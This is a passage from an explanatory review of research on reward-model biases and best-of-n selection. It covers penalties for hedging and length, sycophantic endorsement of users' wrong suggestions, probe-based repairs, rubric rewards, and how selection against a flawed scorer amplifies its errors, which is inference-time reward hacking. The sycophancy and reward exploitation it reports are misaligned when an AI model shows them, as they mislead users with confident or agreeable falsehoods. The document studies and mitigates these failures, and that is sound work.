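Editing one feature at a time can also reveal biases that a benchmark average hides. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way: three from Skywork's second generation, one that Malik and colleagues had trained at the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

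For the length test, they had a language model solve each school mathematics problem in the GSM8K dataset 100 times. They took one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same language model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the original correct solution and with the padded one. A reward model unaffected by length would choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

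The table shows the results, along with those of two further tests on hedging and sycophancy.

| Reward model | Chose the short correct solution | Chose the long correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged | Endorsed a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
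| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it chose the padded solution 83.7% of the time. The four newer models had the opposite fault and were less likely to choose the correct solution when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Part of the drop may be justified, though, if the padding introduced mistakes.

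The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the correct answer and left the wrong answer as a flat statement. The reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average across four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. They also generally favoured the flat statement when both answers were wrong.

Hedging can be a useful clue, since language models may hedge more often when they are wrong. But a penalty this large can cause a false answer stated confidently to score higher than a true answer that hedges. A draft that begins "I'm not certain, but I believe we use all of our brain" could easily score lower than a confident list of exercises.

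The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, each of the five models gave its highest score to a response endorsing it at least 23.7% of the time. The Allen Institute model scored agreement highest for 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58.3% of wrong ones, so much of its near-perfect record with correct users comes from favouring agreement. Among the Skywork models, a higher benchmark rank did not mean less sycophancy. Skywork Llama 8B ranked first in the table that Malik and colleagues published, yet it favoured wrong suggestions more often than Skywork Qwen 8B, which ranked sixth.

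Reward models score one answer at a time, so they can't favour whichever answer comes first, as some AI judges do. But the order of options in a multiple-choice question can still affect their scores. The older model was most accurate when the correct option came last, while the newer ones were more accurate when it came first than when it came last. The effects ranged from under one point to nearly 28, depending on the model and the questions.

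Finally, Fein and colleagues tested whether the reward models favoured the writing style of particular language models. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of a given language model, compared with nine others. This measure correlated weakly with the reward on average, at about 0.1. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

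They interpret this as contamination by style, although text typical of a good model might also be better. The effect matters most for systems that choose among drafts from several models, because they could choose a familiar style over a better answer.

### Removing a bias from a finished model

Fein and colleagues also propose a repair that requires no retraining. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The repair finds the direction in this list that corresponds to the unwanted feature and removes it:

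1. Write pairs of answers that differ only in the feature, such as a hedged and a flat version of the same answer.
2. Run both versions through the reward model and record h for each.
3. Average h over the hedged answers, subtract the average over the flat ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a probe.
4. For every new answer, replace h with h − (p·h)p and calculate the score from what remains.

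After step 4, the score can no longer depend on anything along p. The method works if the model represents the feature mostly along one direction and that direction encodes little other useful information.

It cut the average penalty for hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero, and no model's remaining penalty or bonus exceeded 3.6 points. Correcting for length raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and barely changed its accuracy on short ones. The older model's accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to guessing, so its apparent skill on them had been a preference for length. Removing the effects of option order worked for some models but not others.

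The repair did not fix sycophancy. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, removing the "agrees with the user" direction reduced how often the Allen Institute model endorsed wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, it accepted the user's correct answer only 37.2% of the time, down from 82.6%. On the school mathematics questions, it accepted correct answers far less often and endorsed wrong suggestions more often than before.

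A further check by Fein and colleagues suggests why. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers. The classifiers distinguished hedged answers from unhedged ones well, and perfectly in two models. They were much worse at telling agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one, and for one model did no better than chance. If the internal numbers don't clearly separate the two kinds of agreement, no single direction can be used to remove one and leave the other.

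The repairs had little effect on overall quality. With the repairs for length, hedging and order combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The length repair also improved actual selection only slightly. When the reward models picked from 64 candidates on school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the older model, and none of the four newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. Before the repair, the newer models' scores had hardly varied with length among ordinary drafts of the same solution. The padded solutions in the controlled test were nearly three times as long as the originals, a much larger difference in length than most real candidate pools contain.

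### When a repair moves the problem

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrate it with a length penalty, one of the most common repairs. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to maximise

reward − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100),

where tokens are words or pieces of words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward came from Skywork Llama 8B, one of the five models tested above. They trained four chatbots at each of three strengths.

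| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the chatbot became less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have missed both problems. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

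Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to reduced hedging. Pressure to be brief discourages caveats because they take up tokens, and this reward model already gives them lower scores. That fits the rise in confidence, but the 15-point fall in accuracy is much larger and may have a simpler cause, such as the chatbot having less room to work out an answer. The experiment covers one chatbot and one reward model, and it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

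A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the chatbot and the prompt, so a length penalty would favour them. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

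They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the test answers the same and changes only the chatbot that the developer starts from. The test results are then identical, but the trained chatbot improves in some cases and gets worse in others. Training can push a chatbot towards answers that are rare in the test set, so the developer has to examine what it writes after training.

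The same gap appeared in a published length correction by Huang and colleagues. Across all prompts pooled, the correction cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares drafts for the same prompt, and among those drafts the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The Allen Institute reward model's accuracy at picking mathematics solutions fell by 3.6 points after the correction.

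Fein and Lamparth are listed first and second on both 2026 papers, so they were testing a competitor to their own method. But they hold their own method to the same standard. In a survey of 30 published repairs, they found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, and they list their probe among five repairs that made results worse in at least one setting.

### Other repairs

*InfoRM* (2024), by Yuchun Miao and colleagues, uses an information-theoretic method that trains the reward model to compress its representation of each answer, keeping what helps predict reviewers' choices and discarding the rest. This has an advantage over probes because nobody has to name the biases in advance. But a feature such as length may well help predict those choices, in which case compression is unlikely to remove it.

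In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ignavier Ng and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden factors generate the text, some relevant to the intended preferences and some spurious. They prove that under certain conditions a model can recover the relevant factors from the data. They then train the reward model on those factors alone. The guarantee depends on those conditions, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that separating causes from correlations requires assumptions that preference data can't support.

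Another option is to build the score from parts that people can read. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published description of how its Claude models should behave into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or facilitating harm. A language model grades each answer on the items, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. In their experiments, they used 89 of the items and fitted the weights to a language model's rankings of answers.

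To grade sycophancy, the system removes the user's opinion from the prompt, generates a new answer and checks whether the substance has changed. This measures undeserved agreement more closely than a probe for agreement does, because it doesn't penalise an answer that would have been the same without the user's opinion.

When Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to rankings by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the sycophancy item received a positive weight, even though the ranking instructions discouraged sycophancy. This would have been hard to notice in an ordinary reward model, but here the weight was one number in a list. They changed it to a penalty, used the new score to pick training answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. The model's ratings of writing then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The improvement extended to types of writing absent from the training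 data.

*Sign constraints* can prevent such weights. The developer requires every desirable item to have a weight of zero or more and every undesirable item to have a weight of zero or less, so the data determine only the sizes of the weights. Results were similar with and without these constraints.

In another test, the researchers deliberately added gender bias to the comparisons. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the trained chatbot, while rubric models passed on little, with or without sign constraints. The rubric had an item for whether a response treated people differently by gender, but none for which gender it favoured, so the reward model had no direct way to learn a stereotype.

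Rubrics also have drawbacks. Grading dozens of items for every candidate is slow compared with running one reward model. Grading errors affect which answer is selected, and problems the rubric doesn't cover can go undetected. Gaebler and colleagues selected from fixed pools of candidates, so it is unclear how well a rubric would work when a chatbot is trained directly against it and might learn to exploit its weaknesses.

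### An order of tests for choosing a reward model

The cheapest tests can rule out weak reward models before anyone pays for the expensive ones.

1. Compare benchmark results on the set closest to the intended use. For a system that answers factual questions, the factuality score matters more than the overall average. Differences of a point or two are not worth much.
2. Write a few hundred controlled pairs from real prompts. Set a hedged correct answer against a confident wrong one, and a short correct answer against a long wrong one. Add a user's suggestion to some prompts, making it right in half of them, because a reward model that always sides with the user will look excellent if the user is always right.
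3. Have the chatbot that will be in use write the candidates, let each remaining reward model choose, and check the choices against ground truth. The share of attainable gain shows how much each reward model helps. Compare the chosen drafts with random ones for length, confidence and agreement with the user, since a bias from step 2 may hardly matter if the real drafts don't differ in that respect.
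4. Repair only the biases that affect the choices in step 3. Then repeat steps 2 and 3 in full, including the measurements that looked fine the first time.
5. If the reward model will also train a chatbot, do a short training run and measure accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy before and after. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair on at least two chatbots from different model families, because the same repair can help one and harm another.

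## How selection magnifies a scorer's errors

A scorer that ranks most pairs of answers correctly can still pick mostly wrong answers from a large pool. To see how, suppose a model's drafts on the ten-percent question come in three types:

- 60% correct the myth, and the scorer gives them 1.
- 30% are plainly wrong, and the scorer gives them 0.
- 10% are wrong but persuasive, such as a polished programme of brain exercises, and the scorer gives them 2.

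Three out of four wrong drafts are plainly wrong, so when the scorer is shown one correct and one wrong draft, it rates the correct one higher 75% of the time. This rate is its *pairwise accuracy*.

Best-of-n returns a correct draft only if the pool contains at least one correct draft and no persuasive wrong one. The chance that all n drafts avoid the persuasive type is 0.9ⁿ. In some of those pools every draft is plainly wrong, which has probability 0.3ⁿ, so

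P(selected draft is correct) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ.

| Drafts (n) | Selected draft is correct | Coverage | Pool contains a persuasive wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 72% | 84% | 19% |
| 4 | 65% | 97% | 34% |
| 8 | 43% | 99.9% | 57% |
| 64 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

With two drafts, the scorer helps mostly by rejecting plainly wrong ones, and it achieves half of the attainable gain. With eight, more than half the pools contain a persuasive wrong draft, which the scorer always picks. The share of attainable gain then falls to −42%, even though nearly every pool contains a correct draft. The scorer's pairwise accuracy is 75% in both cases.

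A better scorer delays the drop in accuracy but doesn't prevent it. If 60% of drafts are correct, 38% are plainly wrong and only 2% are wrong but persuasive enough to outscore the correct ones, the scorer's pairwise accuracy is 95%. Best-of-n is then correct 90% of the time with four drafts, 60% with 25 (no better than a random draft) and 27% with 64.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy exactly when the scorer ranks a correct answer above a wrong one more than half the time. With many candidates, the outcome depends on which type of answer gets the very highest scores. Accuracy can therefore rise at first and then fall, if a scorer does better than chance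 on pairs but gives its very highest scores to wrong answers. If a scorer does worse than chance on pairs but gives its very highest scores to correct answers, accuracy falls at first and then rises.

### A formula for any behaviour

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result about how best-of-n changes a behaviour, such as being correct, agreeing with the user or hedging. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Let U be the answer's *score quantile*, the share of the base model's answers to that prompt that score no higher. Then

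change in how often the behaviour occurs = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹).

The covariance is the average of g × Uⁿ⁻¹ minus the product of the averages of g and Uⁿ⁻¹, with all averages over the base model's answers. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have high values of Uⁿ⁻¹.

The exponent is n − 1 because best-of-n returns an answer only if it outscores the other n − 1, which happens with probability Uⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying this by n gives how many times as likely best-of-n is to return that answer as a single draw. With eight candidates, the multiplier is 8 for the highest-scoring possible answer, 3.8 for one at quantile 0.9 and 0.06 for one at the median.

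The proof assumes that no two answers have the same score, so the three-type example needs random tie-breaking. Plainly wrong drafts then fill the quantiles from 0 to 0.3, correct drafts fill those from 0.3 to 0.9, and persuasive wrong drafts fill the rest. Let g be 1 for correct drafts. For n = 2:

- The average of g × U is (0.9² − 0.3²) ÷ 2 = 0.36.
- The average of g is 0.6 and the average of U is 0.5, so their product is 0.30.
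- The covariance is 0.06, and twice that is 0.12.

Accuracy therefore rises by 12 points, from 60% to 72%, as in the table. For any n, the same steps give a change of 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ − 0.6, which matches the direct calculation.

The multiplier also explains why accuracy rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. With two candidates, it is above 1 for every draft in the top half of the scorer's ranking, which includes most of the correct ones. With 64, it is above 1 only for the top 6.4%. The correct drafts all rank below that, so each is less likely to be returned than if one draft were picked at random.

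*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to criticise how researchers evaluate reward models. With 64 candidates, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of the base model's answers almost half the time. Ordinary accuracy measures average over all the answers, so a fault confined to that 1% would hardly change a benchmark score.

Gui and colleagues also prove that drawing more candidates never lowers accuracy if the share of correct answers never falls as the score quantile rises. Accuracy can fall only if that share drops somewhere, as it does above quantile 0.9 in the example. In real candidate pools, they saw accuracy fall rarely, and only in programming tasks.

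### Random errors

A scorer may also make errors that have nothing to do with the type of answer. Suppose quality is a matter of degree, and each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and a random error. Let the two be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer with score s then has an expected true quality of

s × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error) = s ÷ 2.

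The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If true quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The winning score then averages 2.50 above the mean. On average, half of that is error, so true quality gains 1.25. With a perfect scorer, it would gain 1.77.

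Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An answer with an extremely high score usually has both high quality and a lucky error, so its quality is less extreme than its score. A developer who took the winning score at face value would overestimate the answer's quality by a factor of two.

Errors of this kind reduce the gain but never reverse it. With 64 candidates, the gain in true quality is about 1.66, compared with 2.34 for a perfect scorer. The ratio is 71% for any number of candidates.

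### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if very large errors are common enough. Suppose a score equals true quality, except that a fault adds a random bonus of up to a million points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of its quality. With 16 answers, usually none has a faulty score, and the average gain is 1.74. With 5,000 answers, at least one has a faulty score 99.3% of the time. The answer with the largest bonus then wins, and its quality is no better than average, so the gain almost disappears.

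A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the average true quality of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the scorer's errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails compared with it, average quality approaches that of a random answer. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound.

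The difference depends on the most likely way to reach a very high score. When quality and error are both normal, a score of 10 most likely combines 5 points of quality with 5 of error, which is about 70 billion times as likely as 0 points of quality and 10 of error. With heavy-tailed errors, an enormous error alone is more likely than a moderately large error combined with unusually high quality, so a high enough score provides almost no information about quality.

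Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 512 candidates, drawing the scorer's errors from Student-t distributions with tails ranging from very heavy to nearly normal. With the heaviest tails, quality rose and then fell at every correlation between score and quality they tested. With the lightest tails, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although their theory implies that it would eventually return to average. Quality that rises up to 512 candidates could therefore still decline by 10,000.

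Best-of-n may still be less vulnerable to the scorer's errors than training is. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives a limit on how fast the selected answer's score can grow with n for one class of heavy-tailed rewards. It concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem that can affect trained models. But a limit on the score does not guarantee that the selected answer is better than a random one.

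### Testing for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined the distributions of scores from two open reward models. In the most realistic test, the chatbot Llama 7B-chat wrote 16,000 short texts and the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored them. The researchers plotted the scores against those expected from normal and exponential distributions, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also used the Hill estimator, a statistic that settles at a steady value as one looks further into a heavy tail, and it did not settle.

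Results for Starling on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were more ambiguous. A separate search for text that Starling would score as highly as possible found nothing extreme.

This is only indirect evidence against heavy tails in those reward models, because the researchers examined scores and the theorem concerns errors, which can't be measured without ground truth. Samples of this size are also unlikely to reveal a fault that affects one answer in a million.

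Gui and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which uses answers already known to be wrong:

1. Score a large number of wrong answers.
2. For each score s, calculate the share of wrong answers that score above s.
3. Plot the logarithm of that share against s and look at the right-hand end.

If the errors are normally distributed, the curve drops more and more steeply. A straight line indicates an exponential tail, in which case the benefit of extra candidates levels off but doesn't reverse. A curve that keeps flattening indicates a heavy tail. This interpretation assumes that the errors don't depend on whether an answer is right.

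### Errors that depend on the truth

Kwa and colleagues' results imply that selection should not be harmful when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They note that earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI nevertheless found true quality falling under strong optimization, and they think this is probably because errors depend on quality. Errors also depend on quality in the three-type example. No score exceeds 2, so there is no heavy tail, but all the inflated scores belong to wrong answers.

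Wrong answers may also simply have more variable scores than correct ones. This is plausible, since a wrong answer can be anything from gibberish to a fluent imitation of an expert. Yano and colleagues analyse the case in which both groups have normally distributed scores. Correct answers average μ_c with standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers average μ_w with standard deviation σ_w. If μ_c is higher but σ_w is larger, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

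n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² ÷ (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, pairwise accuracy is 73% and n* is about 3,000. If their standard deviation is 1.5, pairwise accuracy is 71% and n* is about 7. The formula is only a rough guide, especially when n is small, but it shows that two scorers with nearly equal pairwise accuracy can perform very differently when used to select answers.

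In simulations by Gui and colleagues, best-of-n could do worse than random selection when the scorer's errors were normally distributed and larger for worse answers. In one simulation where quality rose and then fell as n grew, the scorer's rank accuracy was still 83%.

### Reward tilt

Sycophancy may be one source of scoring errors that depend on whether an answer is true. Shapira and colleagues define a prompt's *reward tilt* as the average score of answers that agree with the user's false belief minus the average score of answers that correct it. They measured it on factual questions from existing datasets. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer by asking "Are you sure?"

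For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by giving the same language model different instructions. They scored the answers with three open reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The tilt was towards agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

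Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and that they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. An encouraging tone could therefore explain part of the tilt. Some prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy. In one example from the paper, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

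The three reward models are also small and fairly old, but the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested still often favoured a user's wrong suggestion.

A model can learn to favour agreement even when reviewers aren't biased towards flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset contains many valid claims, reviewers may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model to associate agreement with reward in general.

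Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of selection. They divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt, had a different language model write ordinary responses, and used the same reward model to pick the best of n drafts. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts tilted towards agreement and fell on the rest.

Results from the second language model show that the tilt carried over to drafts written without instructions to agree or correct. The experiment also shows how selection can reduce sycophancy on average while increasing it for a large minority of prompts, an increase that a developer who looks only at the average would miss.

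But reward tilt compares average scores, while best-of-n depends on the highest ones, so the tilt can favour one kind of answer when best-of-n usually picks another. Suppose half of a model's drafts agree with the user and score 1. The other half correct the user, and one in ten of these is excellent and scores 5, while the rest score 0. Agreeing drafts average 1 and correcting drafts average 0.5, so the tilt favours agreement. Best-of-n picks an agreeing draft 70% of the time with two drafts, but only 4% of the time with 64, because 64 drafts nearly always include an excellent correction.

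The effect also depends on the base model. If the model corrects the user in every draft, selection cannot magnify sycophancy, however biased the scorer is towards it.

### The agreement penalty

One remedy is to subtract points for undeserved agreement:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y), on prompts that contain a false belief.

A(x, y) is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. Shapira and colleagues derive this *agreement penalty* for preference-based training. Among models no more sycophantic than the base model, they look for the one closest to what ordinary training would produce. The solution is to train on the corrected score, with λ just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. They did not test the penalty experimentally.

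Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar penalty with best-of-n. They trained a probe on about 400 examples to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal numbers, and it classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward.

For the test, a chatbot gave feedback on poems after the user had said "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or nothing about it. GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive. The chatbot was rated more sycophantic the more its tone changed with the user's opinion. When a reward model called UltraRM chose among up to 32 drafts, sycophancy increased with the number of drafts, but with the penalty it decreased.

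With a second reward model, Starling-RM, selection using the ordinary scores instead reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM's synthetic training data may have contained less human bias, or that the model was too small to learn to favour sycophancy.

Both results show that a penalty can change which drafts are selected. But poem feedback has no ground truth, so they don't show that the selected drafts were more accurate. The probe's training data also included feedback on other poems, which makes this an easier test than an unfamiliar kind of sycophancy would be.

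The penalty depends on reliably detecting undeserved agreement. A probe trained only on matters of opinion learned to treat all agreement as sycophantic, so Papadatos and Freedman added examples in which the user was right and labelled agreement in those cases as non-sycophantic. Such examples may not be enough, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models' internal numbers often differ little between deserved and undeserved agreement.

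A question can also imply a belief without stating it. Someone who asks how to train the unused ninety percent of their brain assumes a myth, and an answer can support that myth just by offering exercises. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to tell from mild endorsement, and that optimizing against an imperfect detector may exploit its mistakes.

The three-type example shows how much a few missed answers matter. Suppose the persuasive wrong drafts all agree with the user, and a penalty of 1.5 lowers the score of each one the detector catches from 2 to 0.5. If the detector catches them all, a correct draft wins whenever the pool contains one, and accuracy with 64 drafts is nearly 100%. If it misses one in ten, 1% of all drafts are wrong answers that still score 2. Accuracy is then 92% with eight drafts, but with 64 it drops to 53%, which is worse than picking a draft at random.

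## How many candidates to draw and how to pick among them

A developer who knows a scorer has faults can draw fewer drafts, sometimes choose a draft other than the top-scoring one, or correct the scores before choosing. All three limit how far selection moves a system's output from what its base model would have written, so researchers compare them using a common measure of that distance.

### Measuring how far selection moves

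The *KL divergence* measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. It is the average, over the answers returned, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each answer's probability. Picking a candidate at random gives a divergence of 0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n the multiplier is nUⁿ⁻¹, where U is the answer's score quantile, so its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log U. The winner's quantile is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages −1/n. Therefore

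KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Drafts (n) | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 10.00 |

Going from 64 drafts to 1,000 multiplies the cost by about 16 but adds only 2.7 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two drafts tie, but identical drafts always do. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence for every prompt. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. Selection can at most make it return the same word every time, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 for 64 drafts. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is usually close for them.

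KL divergence measures distance and not direction, so a useless scorer can move the answers as far as a good one.

### The first measurements

Measuring how quality changes with n requires judging answers picked from pools of many sizes, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote n drafts, a proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that draft.

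On average, the winner's gold score first rose with n and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the gain over a random draft:

gain = d(α − βd).

α measures how useful the proxy is at the start, and β measures how quickly its errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 when n is about 150 drafts. It is 0.90 with 16 drafts, 0.99 with 64, and still 0.95 with 1,000. Selection becomes worse than a random draft only beyond about 24 million drafts. On a curve like this, a developer can miss the best n by a factor of several and lose little of the gain, and drawing too few drafts takes less compute than drawing too many.

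Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it with up to 60,000. Few results in this field include an advance prediction like this.

They also varied the sizes of the models and the dataset:

- Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the harm from overoptimization set in more slowly.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons helped. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, but collecting four times as many did.
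- When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the drafts instead of a 1.2-billion one, selection gained less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The gold score, however, is another reward model's rating, not a measure of truth. In one example from the paper, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten drafts, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer, the sponge.

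Gao and colleagues caution that results for individual questions do not follow the average curve. They also acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that their experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels but not how far those labels depart from what people want. They add that reward models may resemble one another, so a proxy could agree with a gold model more than it would with people.

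### More comparisons or more drafts

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers train a reward model on M comparisons and allow selection a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

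σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M.

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even with exact knowledge of their quality, one could only pick the best, and the best of 2pM normally distributed values averages no more than about σ√(2 log 2pM) above the mean. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, and the proof can account for this only through p.

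To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a chatbot-comparison website and paired off the responses to each prompt, which gave 300,000 comparisons in total. Then, on 128 new prompts, they measured the highest gold score each proxy reached with any n up to 8,192.

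For the smallest proxies, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With ten reward models per fit, the first two are too close to tell apart, but for the two larger proxies trained on error-free labels, the tests favoured √(log M). The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model.

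Returns to data therefore diminish quickly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 40%. In the experiment, extra comparisons always came from new prompts, so the results do not show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of what the reward model has learned, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Since K is about log n − 1 for best-of-n, their advice makes n proportional to pM, the number of relevant comparisons.

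That advice describes how the number of drafts, n, should grow, but it can't supply an actual value. Aouad and colleagues prove a guaranteed gain that depends on log(p√(2M)) and an upper limit that depends on roughly log(pM). With a million comparisons and p at 1%, the two gains differ by less than a factor of two, but they correspond to about 37 and about 27,000 drafts. Nobody can measure p directly either, so a developer still has to find n by experiment.

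### Picking below the top score

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the word *hedging* for deliberately selecting less hard than the scores would allow. One way is *soft best-of-n*:

1. Draw n drafts and compute each score r.
2. Give each draft the weight exp(λr).
3. Pick one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

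At λ = 0 the pick is random, and as λ grows the method approaches plain best-of-n. At λ = 1, a draft that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely to win.

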